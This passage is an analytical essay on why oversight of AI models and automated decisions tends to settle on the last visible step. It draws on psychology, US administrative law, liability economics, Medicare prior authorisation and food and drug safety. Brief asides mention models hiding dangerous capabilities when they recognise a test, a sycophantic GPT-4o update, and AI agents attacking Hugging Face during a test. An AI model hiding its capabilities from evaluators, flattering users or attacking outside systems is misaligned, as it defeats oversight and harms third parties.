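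A trigger based on measured capabilities would track the risk more directly, but the duties would begin only once someone had measured them. If the developer tests only the finished model, that may be after staff have started using earlier versions. Testing during training would identify dangerous capabilities sooner, though models that recognise a test may still hide them.

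## Why does oversight settle on the last visible step?

Laws on frontier models and laws on automated decisions deal with different harms, but many of the duties they impose begin when a model reaches outsiders or a person receives a decision. Psychology, administrative law, political science and the study of accidents offer five explanations for this. Several may be true at once, but they point to different remedies.

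The evidence for this pattern comes from individual cases. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. But he chose only documents that discuss how people use or oversee algorithms, so the survey can't show how often governments check a final decision and neglect the steps before it.

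### The last person to act

When a chain of events ends badly, people see some of the events as more important causes than others. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, described such chains to participants and asked how much each event had caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. Participants gave higher ratings to intentional actions than to unintentional ones or physical events, and to later events than to earlier ones. A manager who clicks "reject" acts both late and intentionally, while the engineer who chose the filter's training data acted months earlier and had no particular applicant in mind.

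Breaking a rule also makes someone look more like a cause. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative staff may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Most participants said the professor caused the problem, although both took a pen.

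To explain such results, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that we judge causes by imagining how things might have gone differently, and that norms influence which alternatives come to mind. These norms include what people should do and what they usually do. It is easier to imagine the professor leaving the pen alone than the assistant doing so.

This could explain why a flawed but ordinary choice attracts little attention. The Society of Actuaries judged care management algorithms by how well they predicted spending, so people in that industry had little reason to consider predicting something else. A broken norm can draw attention to an early step. If two people do the same thing one after the other, observers tend to call the later one the cause, but this preference almost disappears when only the earlier person broke a norm. The Dutch data protection regulator condemned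 the tax authority's risk model, which came well before any demand for repayment, because it treated people differently according to their nationality.

The law has a similar idea. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, describes a man who drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken. The fire is about to die when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on it. Most people, and most courts, would say that the stranger caused the forest fire. Lawyers call the stranger's conduct an intervening act, and it can free the person who acted earlier from responsibility for what follows.

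However, Hart and Honoré's principle applies only if the later act is free, deliberate and informed. A manager who rejects a candidate after reading an AI summary that left out the candidate's best answer is not well informed, so under this principle the decision should not excuse whoever supplied the summary. The legal doctrine therefore gives less support to blaming the last person than the psychology might suggest.

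Causal judgement better explains why investigations focus on the last visible step than why routine checks are placed there. Participants in these experiments knew that something had already gone wrong, whereas a company designing a release review is not yet blaming anyone. If the theory is right, attention could also shift to earlier human choices as AI agents carry out more of the later steps. Nobody approved the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so the last relevant human choices were about how to set up and supervise the test. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about the safeguards on that test.

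### What a court can review

A person who objects to something a US federal agency has done can usually sue only over "final agency action". This phrase comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies make decisions. Courts take their test for whether an action is final from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997).

The case was about water in the Klamath Irrigation Project, which the federal Bureau of Reclamation runs in Oregon and California. Another agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, concluded in a formal opinion that the project was likely to jeopardise two endangered species of fish. The Service said keeping two reservoirs above minimum levels would avoid this, and the Bureau agreed to do this. Two irrigation districts and the operators of two ranches expected to get less water, so they sued the Service.

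The government replied that any harm would come from the Bureau's later decision about how to divide the water. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that people can trace a harm to someone who did not take "the very last step in the chain of causation" if the earlier step had a "determinative or coercive effect" on whoever acted next. In theory the Bureau could ignore the opinion, but agencies very rarely ignored such opinions, and anyone who knowingly harmed the fish outside the opinion's terms risked fines and prison.

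Whether the opinion was final was a separate question, and the Court set two conditions:

- The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so it cannot be tentative or a step along the way.
- The action must determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

The Service's opinion met both parts of the Court's test because the Service had finished its work and the opinion gave the Bureau legal permission to harm some of the fish, but only under stated conditions. The Court contrasted this with two earlier cases, one about a census report and the other about a list of military bases to close. Officials had sent those documents to the president only as advice, so they were not final. The Court presented its test as a summary of existing doctrine, and according to Hickman (2023) the test still provides the framework for deciding what is final.

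The Court also reasoned that without a finality requirement, any procedural mistake could lead to a lawsuit before the agency had settled the matter. An agency might spend years defending a draft it would have corrected anyway, and judges would have to assess work that was still changing.

A decision can be final without being the last step in a process. In *Army Corps v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court again reviewed a relatively early step, an official finding that federal water law applied to a piece of land. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, the Court held that the finding was final, so the landowners did not have to wait for a permit decision.

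The condition about legal consequences is harder for informal steps to meet. Hylas (2017) argues in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act* that this condition seems to stop courts from reviewing guidance that lacks the force of law until an agency enforces it. But people may change their behaviour as soon as guidance appears. *Judicial Review of Agency Guidance* (2014) points out that the people affected can experience such guidance as final.

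Suppose a federal agency uses a model to score benefit claims for possible fraud. The choice of training data probably has no legal consequences for any claimant, so nobody could challenge it directly. A score that officials are free to ignore resembles the census report, even if they nearly always follow it. The CJEU reached a different result in SCHUFA because lenders drew strongly on the score in practice. Under *Bennett*, that influence could help trace a harm to the score, but the score would also need legal consequences to be final.

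A claimant who loses a benefit can still sue over that decision, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court examine earlier steps when it reviews the final one. The finality requirement therefore limits when a lawsuit can start more than what judges can examine afterwards. But if the model selects a claimant for investigation and officials then clear them, the claimant may never receive a decision to challenge.

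This doctrine applies only to federal agencies, so it cannot explain the whole pattern. No such rule led OpenAI to rely on a release review or employers to treat a manager's choice as the point of control.

### What an overseer can see and afford

In a 1984 article, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to supervise agencies (summarised in Magazinnik, 2020, *Introduction to the American Political Process*). In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In a "fire alarm", Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to go to court, and responds when they complain.

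McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer responding to complaints from the public and interest groups ("fire alarms") to looking for problems themselves ("police patrols"). Patrols take a lot of time and may turn up problems that no voter cares about. With fire alarms, other people do much of the monitoring, and legislators can take credit for solving a problem that somebody has noticed. They concluded that Congress does not neglect oversight, even when it seems to do little monitoring of its own.

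Oversight that relies on complaints works only if people can tell that something has harmed them. A final decision is easy to complain about because it has a date and a recipient, and often comes with a letter explaining how to appeal. The effect of an earlier step may be invisible to everyone who receives such a letter.

Suppose a bank changes its filter, and refusals among 1,000 similar applicants rise from 30% to 36%. The bank now sends out 360 refusals, 60 of which result from the change. None of the 360 people can tell whether they are among the 60. Each can dispute their own refusal, but they have no particular reason to complain about the filter. An analyst who compared the two refusal rates would see the change at once, but somebody would have to pay for that kind of patrol.

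New York City's experience with hiring tools fits this explanation. The city relied mainly on complaints and received almost none, but auditors who checked found many potential violations.

Political scientists disagree about whether Congress behaves as McCubbins and Schwartz predicted. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Much of its routine oversight does not respond to any particular alarm. But LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes a study by political scientist Elaine Kamarck, who thinks Congress still reacts to scandals but has become less willing to monitor agencies in advance. The total amount of oversight doesn't settle this question, because it includes both hearings held after a scandal and inspections that might have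 prevented one.

Professional auditors also look for things they can check. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations make themselves auditable by creating procedures and records for auditors to inspect. Auditors may then examine the procedures more closely than the work. A human sign-off suits this kind of audit. A company can easily prove that a person approved all 10,000 of its AI system's recommendations, but it would need an experiment to find out how many bad ones that person would catch.

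OpenAI showed the same preference for what is easy to count when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, trusting test scores and user ratings over its expert testers' unease.

If visibility determines where oversight settles, oversight should also settle on early steps that are easy to measure. For example, lawmakers use training compute to decide which models to cover, even though training happens long before release.

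People can also focus on a step that comes before the decisive one, which the theory about late human acts would not predict. Magazinnik gives an example from the political scientist Rachel Potter. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, runs to more than 2,400 pages but does not settle who pays for contraception. The Department of Health and Human Services decided later that women could get it without a charge, in a rule that attracted much less notice than the vote in Congress. Americans still tend to credit the act itself.

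Some checks are missed for reasons other than cost and visibility. The vendor pymetrics could probably have compared selection rates for each position at little cost, but its researchers pooled the data across positions.

### Who sets the options

In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists such as Robert Dahl studied power by looking at who got their way in actual decisions, which made power easier to observe. A textbook from Salt Lake Community College gives the example of a vote to override a president's veto, but adds that the method draws attention to obvious kinds of power at the expense of subtler ones.

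Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this criticism in their 1962 essay "Two Faces of Power", arguing that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from reaching a decision. If a town council never discusses a factory's pollution, the factory's owner may have great influence, but there is no vote to study.

A standard example from voting theory shows how much influence someone can have without casting a deciding vote. Three committee members rank three candidates:

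| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

The chair puts two candidates to a vote, and the winner then faces the third. If the chair starts with A against B, A wins by two votes to one and then loses to C by the same margin. If the chair starts with B against C, A is appointed, and if the chair starts with A against C, B is appointed. The chair can get any of the three appointed by choosing which pair goes first. An observer who watched only the votes would see three people choosing freely each time.

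Hiring filters and targeting software can similarly set the options, though the person who makes the final decision still has a real choice among them.

Officials can also limit their overseers' later choices. According to Magazinnik, Potter thinks the theory of alarms and patrols misses how agencies respond to the procedures others impose on them. An agency acts before its overseers do and can write rules that bind it in ways it likes. A company might gain a similar advantage by connecting an AI tool to all its other software before anyone reviews the tool, since the reviewer would then have to consider how hard it would be to remove.

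Critics of Bachrach and Baratz objected that researchers cannot observe a decision that never took place. This is less of a problem with software, which can record what it removes. At Jobindex, recruiters searched beyond the AI's list and contacted a more balanced group, which gives some idea of what the list had left out. Researchers can also run old applications through a different filter and see who would have passed.

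Still, people who control an early step do not always try to protect their control. The manufacturer of the care management algorithm confirmed the researchers' results on its own data, then worked with the researchers to test a new label. OpenAI asked California to regulate models still in training. We would expect more resistance if agenda power were the main explanation, although both companies acted only after a problem was known.

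### Who benefits from a human at the end

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the way human operators protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it.

Some of Elish's cases come from aviation, where automated systems gradually took over more of the flying while the pilot remained responsible. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic and its autopilot switched off. The pilots mishandled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them when those conditions arose.

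Green describes a similar division of blame in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers for relying on it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which meant officers would have to reject nearly all of its matches. Green argues that the police leaders and vendors who put such a tool into use bore more of the responsibility than the officers.

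A human reviewer can also help an organisation promote an algorithm. Green cites Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When people raised concerns, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. An organisation that makes both claims can credit the algorithm when things go well and hold its staff responsible when they don't.

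Adding a reviewer can also save a company money if a narrowly written law then no longer applies to the decision. Reviewing 10,000 applications at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, which may cost less than a proper study of the filter. Business groups raised concerns about the cost of compliance before California narrowed the conditions under which its rules apply, and Colorado's new law drops most of the early checks in the law it replaced.

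None of this proves that the people involved wanted to avoid responsibility. A business can sincerely believe that a broad law would cover harmless software, and operators can end up being blamed without anyone having planned it. Showing intent would require evidence such as internal discussions of why a company added a reviewer.

Institutions with nothing to sell also rely on a human to make the final decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, in sentencing. The court allowed it because judges kept their discretion, but worried about errors and bias and required written warnings to accompany the scores. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

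Green thinks the court's reasoning is inconsistent. Judges have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and then its quality matters. The court had no product to defend, so self-interest seems a weaker explanation for its reasoning than a tendency to see the judge as the real cause of the sentence.

### Where the explanations disagree

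| Explanation | Where oversight should settle | What could move it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | On the last intentional human act | A clear breach of a rule at an earlier step |
| Reviewability | On steps with legal consequences | A law that gives an earlier step legal consequences |
| Observability and cost | On steps that are easy to count or complain about | Records and cheap measurements of earlier steps |
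| Agenda power | On the choice among the options presented | A way to challenge or add to the options |
| Interests | Where powerful organisations face the least blame and cost | Liability for whoever controls the earlier step |

Observability and cost explain the widest range of AI cases. They apply to companies as well as governments, and to models as well as decisions about people. They also explain why lawmakers regulate models by training compute but struggle to regulate internal models that they may not know exist. They explain little about who takes the blame after a failure. The interests of those involved better explain the Detroit case, where everybody could see that the police had used facial recognition, but the companies and the police chief still blamed the officers.

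A remedy aimed at the wrong cause may achieve little. If investigators tend to stop at the last person who acted, one remedy is for them to examine each earlier step before naming anyone responsible. But this remedy would not help a rejected job applicant who never learns that a filter existed. The applicant would benefit more if employers had to record whom their filters remove and compare the results across groups.

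Records are of limited use if nobody who reads them wants to act on them. A vendor might collect selection rates for every position but keep publishing only the average because it looks better. Making the vendor liable for disparities in individual positions would give it a reason to fix them, but a court could enforce that liability only if someone outside the company could get the figures for each position.

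## When is the last step the right place for oversight?

Oversight may be placed at the last visible step because of cost, habit and self-interest, but that doesn't show it belongs elsewhere. There are good reasons to check at the end, and one of the clearest comes from computer networking.

### Faults that nobody predicted

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses how to copy a file from one computer to another without damaging it. The disk may misread the file, a program may copy it wrongly, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A designer could add a check at every step, but would have to think of every fault. Alternatively, the receiving computer can reread the finished copy and calculate a checksum, a number that almost certainly changes if the file does. If the checksum differs from the original file's, the computers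 copy the file again.

This single check covers all these faults, including ones the designer never considered. At MIT, a network checked data on each trip between gateways, the computers that link local networks, and programmers assumed this made transmission reliable. But one gateway sometimes swapped two bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. The errors corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

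Similar reasoning favours testing a finished AI model. Each change in OpenAI's GPT-4o update had looked beneficial alone, so a test of the combined model had the best chance of revealing its sycophancy. Narayanan (2026), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues for looking even later, at the organisations that use an algorithm, because the algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. For example, a vendor that tests a hiring model can't know how each employer will use the scores.

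File copying has two advantages that many AI decisions lack. The original file's checksum provides an exact test of whether the copy is correct, while employers have no such test for the right person to hire. The sending computer also has a record of which file should arrive, but a hiring manager doesn't know which applicants a filter removed.

Saltzer and colleagues still recommend some earlier checks to save effort. Suppose a network loses one message in 100. A file that takes 100 messages arrives complete on about 37% of attempts, and one that takes 500 messages on fewer than 1%. The final check would catch every failure, but the computers would spend most of their time resending files. Reviewers have much the same problem when they have to reject most of what an AI system produces.

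Early checks can also waste effort. Saltzer and colleagues point out that building a check into a shared network adds overhead to every application, including those that don't need it. Suppose an AI company trains 500 small experimental models a year and releases five. If each review costs the same, reviewing all 500 costs 100 times as much as reviewing the five, and most of the money goes on reviewing research that would never have harmed anyone. This is a good reason to wait until release, unless the experiments themselves can cause harm, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

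### Facts about the individual case

Some relevant facts emerge only when someone considers a particular person. A lender choosing training data for its filter can't know that a future applicant will miss two payments because of a hospital stay. The applicant can explain this to a loan officer, and can contest a refusal if the officer ignores it.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, discusses the idea that justice requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this "individual justice". A model trained on past borrowers generalises from them by design, so making it more accurate would not meet this requirement. Someone who accepts the argument may want a human to consider each case even if the model makes fewer mistakes.

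Binns also identifies two difficulties. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, which is hard if one officer excuses missed payments after an illness and another doesn't. Organisations may apply human judgement unevenly. For example, the British recruiting manager read the highest-scoring candidates' answers but only glanced at the lowest-scoring ones.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports that European law has embraced a right to a human decision and that American law is moving in the same direction, but that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. An organisation might therefore claim to respect it by having someone glance at a score. Even a strong version of the right would still require earlier checks, because an officer can take an applicant's illness into account only if the filter lets the application through.

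### Making companies pay for harm

A regulator who inspects a company's earlier steps has to work out which ones matter, and the company usually knows more about those steps than the regulator does. If the company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to find the best fix itself. Suppose Lender A had to pay $1,000 to every creditworthy applicant it refused. Halving its filter's error rate would save $81,000, while halving its officer's would save $21,000, so it would want to improve the filter even if no regulator knew the filter existed.

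Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out when this incentive is strong enough. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only the threat of lawsuits instead minimises

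x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that it is sued after an accident, y is its assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the company can pay in full, the two expressions are identical, and the company takes the right amount of care without a regulator. Otherwise it takes too little. A regulator can require more care, but in Shavell's model the regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do. It has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for some companies and too lax for others.

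In Shavell's numerical example, the potential harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 and the probability of an accident is e^(−0.1x). Liability works better than the best uniform standard if companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard works better if they have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued. In the first two cases, combining liability with a lower standard works better than either alone.

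In the example, a company also takes less care when victims are less likely to sue. A company that can pay in full chooses the level of care at which the probability of an accident is 10/(q × h). If it could cause $50,000 of harm, that probability is one in 5,000 when victims always sue and one in 500 when they sue only one time in ten.

Liability therefore works best when victims can detect the harm, trace it to whoever caused it and collect compensation. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But a job applicant rejected by a biased filter may never suspect it, and a developer whose model caused a disaster might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

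Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) also compares the administrative costs of liability and regulation. These tend to favour liability, because courts get involved only after harm, while regulators have to check companies that never hurt anyone. But courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, and that safety standards set in advance can encourage it if companies that comply face smaller penalties or none. An AI developer might therefore welcome an early check that protected it in court.

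### Four conditions for relying on a final review

The case for a final check is strongest when the check can stop nearly every harmful action. To stop one, a final review has to meet four conditions:

1. The case reaches the reviewer.
2. The error is visible in what the reviewer sees.
3. The reviewer has independent information, enough time, and the authority to reject the recommendation.
4. The action can still be stopped.

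Small failures add up. Suppose 90% of harmful cases reach the reviewer, the error is visible in 90% of those, the reviewer is equipped to reject 90% of those, and 90% of the rejections come in time. Even if the reviewer never makes a mistake, the review stops only about 66% of the harmful cases.

Errors that appear only as differences between groups, such as the racial disparity in the care management scores, fail the second condition, however careful each doctor is. A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still be careless, so an organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

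### Stock orders that a final check could have stopped

A check on stock orders can meet all four conditions, although the best example comes from a company that didn't have one. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, an ordinary automated program that sent orders to stock exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. Orders meant for the new code activated an old function, which kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades.

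Knight had checks before orders reached the router, but those checks could not catch a fault inside it, just as the checks between MIT's gateways missed the swapped bytes. The SEC said Knight needed controls immediately before orders went to the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Every order would have passed through that check, and the error would have been obvious because the router was trading far more shares than customers had requested. The check could have used the customers' original orders as independent information and blocked the excess orders automatically. The check's designer would not have needed to know about the old function or the missing code.

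Human monitoring did not meet the conditions. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind during heavy trading.

A final check would have limited the loss without repairing the router. The SEC (2013) also faulted how Knight tested and installed code, and said the company had not adequately considered the root causes of earlier incidents. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

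### Medical requests stuck in a queue

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in January 2026. Patients in six states now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes two safeguards near the end of the process. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

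Between January and March, CMS confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records about the pilot by suing CMS. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports similar complaints from doctors and patients, and federal officials' view that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs.

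The clinician's review fails the first condition because it covers only denials. A request stuck in a backlog has not been denied, so the patient can wait for weeks without a clinician reviewing it. If paperwork is missing, the file the clinician sees may seem to justify a denial. A suspicious pattern of denials may be visible only across many files. Even when the clinician or an appeal corrects a decision, the patient has already waited.

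The payment rule resembles liability as Shavell describes it and has the same weakness. The companies' pay depends on requests that did not lead to a paid claim, so a company can still profit from a wrong denial if the patient doesn't appeal. Backlogs and lost paperwork don't prove that the AI was at fault, since poor staffing can also cause them.

### Appeals as a remedy and as the only safeguard

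Appeals can help many people and still leave most errors uncorrected. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval in 2024, according to the health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals at least partly succeeded. These figures cover decisions whether or not insurers used AI.

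That makes about 380,000 successful appeals, compared with about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. If just over one in ten of the unappealed denials would also have been overturned, more mistakes went uncorrected than were corrected on appeal. The real share is unknown. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor supplies a missing document.

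How often people appeal is also a poor guide to where the mistakes are. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport in 2022 but only 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and supplies, such as powered wheelchairs and artificial legs. Yet 63.9% of the equipment appeals succeeded, compared with 26.3% of the ambulance appeals.

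Insurers may reconsider a denial more carefully when an independent body will review their decision. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The figure was 47% in privately managed plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three markets where an independent body automatically reviews every denial that the insurer upholds. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this review gives insurers a reason to examine a denial more closely when a patient first appeals. The markets differ in other ways, so independent review may explain only part of the gap.

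Insurers can also use successful appeals to find faults in their earlier steps. If most appeals about one kind of equipment succeed, changing the rule behind those denials would also help the patients who never appealed.

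## How did food safety, drug making and banking move checks earlier?

An insurer that changes a rule because its denials keep being overturned on appeal is using a final check to fix an earlier step. Food producers, drug makers and banks now go further and check much of the process itself. Food producers and drug makers began doing this partly because tests of finished goods can easily miss a serious problem.

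### What a small sample misses

Suppose a factory makes a batch of 10,000 jars of food and 1% of them are contaminated. Testing a jar means opening it, so the factory tests only 20. Each has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance of finding at least one contaminated jar is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The factory would therefore ship about 82% of such batches, each with around 100 contaminated jars.

| Share of jars contaminated | Chance that 20 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
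|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Testing twenty jars will almost certainly reveal widespread contamination but will usually miss a low level of it. The calculation also assumes that the test is always accurate and that the bad jars are spread randomly through the batch. If an oven has a cold corner and staff take their samples from the middle, they may never find the problem.

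The same tests reveal more about the factory than about any one batch. If the factory makes 250 such batches a year, it will test 5,000 jars and find about 50 contaminated ones. By then its managers will know that something is wrong with the process, but they will have shipped most of the bad batches.

### From astronaut food to meat plants

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), now the standard approach to food safety, began with meals for astronauts. NASA worked on the meals in the early 1960s with the food company Pillsbury and the US Army's Natick Laboratories. At first the team tested finished food and destroyed batch after batch, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. Proving the food safe took so much testing that little was left to use, according to a history in the trade magazine *Food Safety*.

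For the Apollo missions, NASA told its contractors to identify every point where a critical system could fail. Paul Lachance of NASA and Howard Bauman of Pillsbury applied this method to food. They looked for hazards at each step of production, decided how to control them, and took frequent measurements at the steps where control was critical.

Pillsbury presented the method publicly in 1971. After canned soup caused two deaths from botulism that summer, the canning industry asked for regulation, and HACCP rules for makers of low-acid canned food followed in 1973. Rules for meat and poultry came only after a 1993 outbreak linked to undercooked Jack in the Box burgers killed four children and made 732 other people ill, according to the National Law Review (2021).

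The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) already had inspectors in every plant it regulated, but they relied mainly on sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. FSIS's 1996 rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry. The rule estimated that bacteria on these products caused up to 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year. The final check had also weakened the plants' own sense of responsibility. The rule described plants that assumed they could sell anything in which the inspector had found no problem.

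### How a plant chooses its control points

Under the 1996 rule, a plant lists the hazards that are reasonably likely to occur in each process. It then identifies the critical control points, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. FSIS suggested a decision tree for this but did not require it. A plant using the tree checks whether a step removes the hazard, whether contamination could otherwise reach an unacceptable level, and whether a later step will control the hazard.

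The critical step in food production is sometimes a late one. When a plant grinds beef and cooks it into patties, grinding can spread *Salmonella* through the meat, but proper cooking kills it, so cooking is the critical control point for that hazard. Cooking doesn't remove metal fragments, so the plant may also need a metal detector near the end of the line. A plant that sells the patties raw has no cooking step, so it must control bacteria earlier, for example by keeping the meat cold.

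For each critical control point, the plant sets a measurable limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and monitors whether it is met. If a batch misses the limit, the plant must decide what to do with the food and correct the cause. It must also keep records and periodically verify that the whole system works. Government inspectors can read those records, watch employees do the checks and take their own samples.

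FSIS kept final tests as a check on the process. For broiler chickens, it took 51 samples at a plant and allowed up to 12 to test positive for *Salmonella*. A plant with a true contamination rate of 20% would pass about 80% of the time, and one at 40% only about 1% of the time. The tests could reveal a badly run plant, but they could not show that a particular chicken was safe.

### What happened to contamination

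Contamination fell at first. In the first year of testing at large plants, 10.9% of broiler samples contained *Salmonella*, compared with 20% in a national survey before the rule. The rate for ground beef fell from 7.5% to 4.8%. But the broiler rate had risen to 16.3% by 2005. These figures don't show how much HACCP changed contamination, because there was no comparison with similar plants that didn't use it, and FSIS did not choose its samples to estimate a national rate.

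The effect on people's health is harder to establish. An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most other food, told NASA that health authorities had become better at detecting outbreaks while companies were becoming better at preventing them. The number of known *Salmonella* outbreaks generally rose between the 1990s and early 2000s, but confirmed cases in them fell. In 2022 FSIS acknowledged that *Salmonella* illness had not observably declined, even though contamination of poultry had.

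Critics objected from the start that companies would be inspecting themselves. Under HACCP, a plant writes its own plan, chooses its own control points and takes most of the measurements. About 2,000 people and organisations told FSIS that HACCP should not replace government inspection of each carcass. FSIS replied that the law still required this inspection, but said it would review how inspectors carried it out.

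FSIS also dropped its proposals to require antimicrobial treatments and specific cooling rates, after companies argued that they should choose their own methods as long as they met the *Salmonella* limits. Without those requirements, the limits mattered more. But in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled in *Supreme Beef v. USDA* that FSIS could not shut down a Texas grinding plant simply for exceeding them, because the bacteria might have arrived in the meat it bought. A final test could show that the beef was contaminated, but not which company had contaminated it.

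### Proving that a drug factory works

Since 1962, US law has regulated how companies make drugs as well as the drugs themselves. A drug counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if every tablet is chemically perfect.

In 1970 and 1971, contaminated intravenous fluids caused bloodstream infections at 25 US hospitals. Investigators traced the bacteria to the liners of a new type of screw cap. This and several similar failures led FDA officials to propose in the mid-1970s that manufacturers should have to prove that a process reliably produces what it is supposed to. This is called process validation, and the FDA's current guidance, issued in 2011, divides it into three stages.

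Suppose a company makes a tablet that contains a small amount of a powerful drug. During process design, it studies how the speed and duration of mixing affect how evenly the drug spreads through the powder. During process qualification, it checks the factory's equipment and makes full-scale batches, with more sampling than usual. Once it starts selling the tablets, it keeps collecting data to detect drift, a stage the FDA calls continued process verification. If it later changes the mixer, it may have to repeat some of the earlier work.

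In most cases, a laboratory must still test each batch of a drug before release to confirm the identity and strength of its active ingredient. This test can catch a mislabelled drum or a badly wrong dose, whatever the cause.

For sterility, the final test adds much less. The standard test for a large batch of an injectable drug uses 20 containers, while manufacturers that sterilise with heat usually aim for no more than one contaminated container in a million. At that rate, testing 20 containers would find a contaminated one in about one of every 50,000 batches. Even if faulty sterilisation left 1% of containers contaminated, the test would miss the problem 82% of the time. The best evidence of sterility is a record showing that enough heat reached every part of the load. The FDA therefore lets some manufacturers release heat-sterilised drugs based on these records, without the final sterility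 test.

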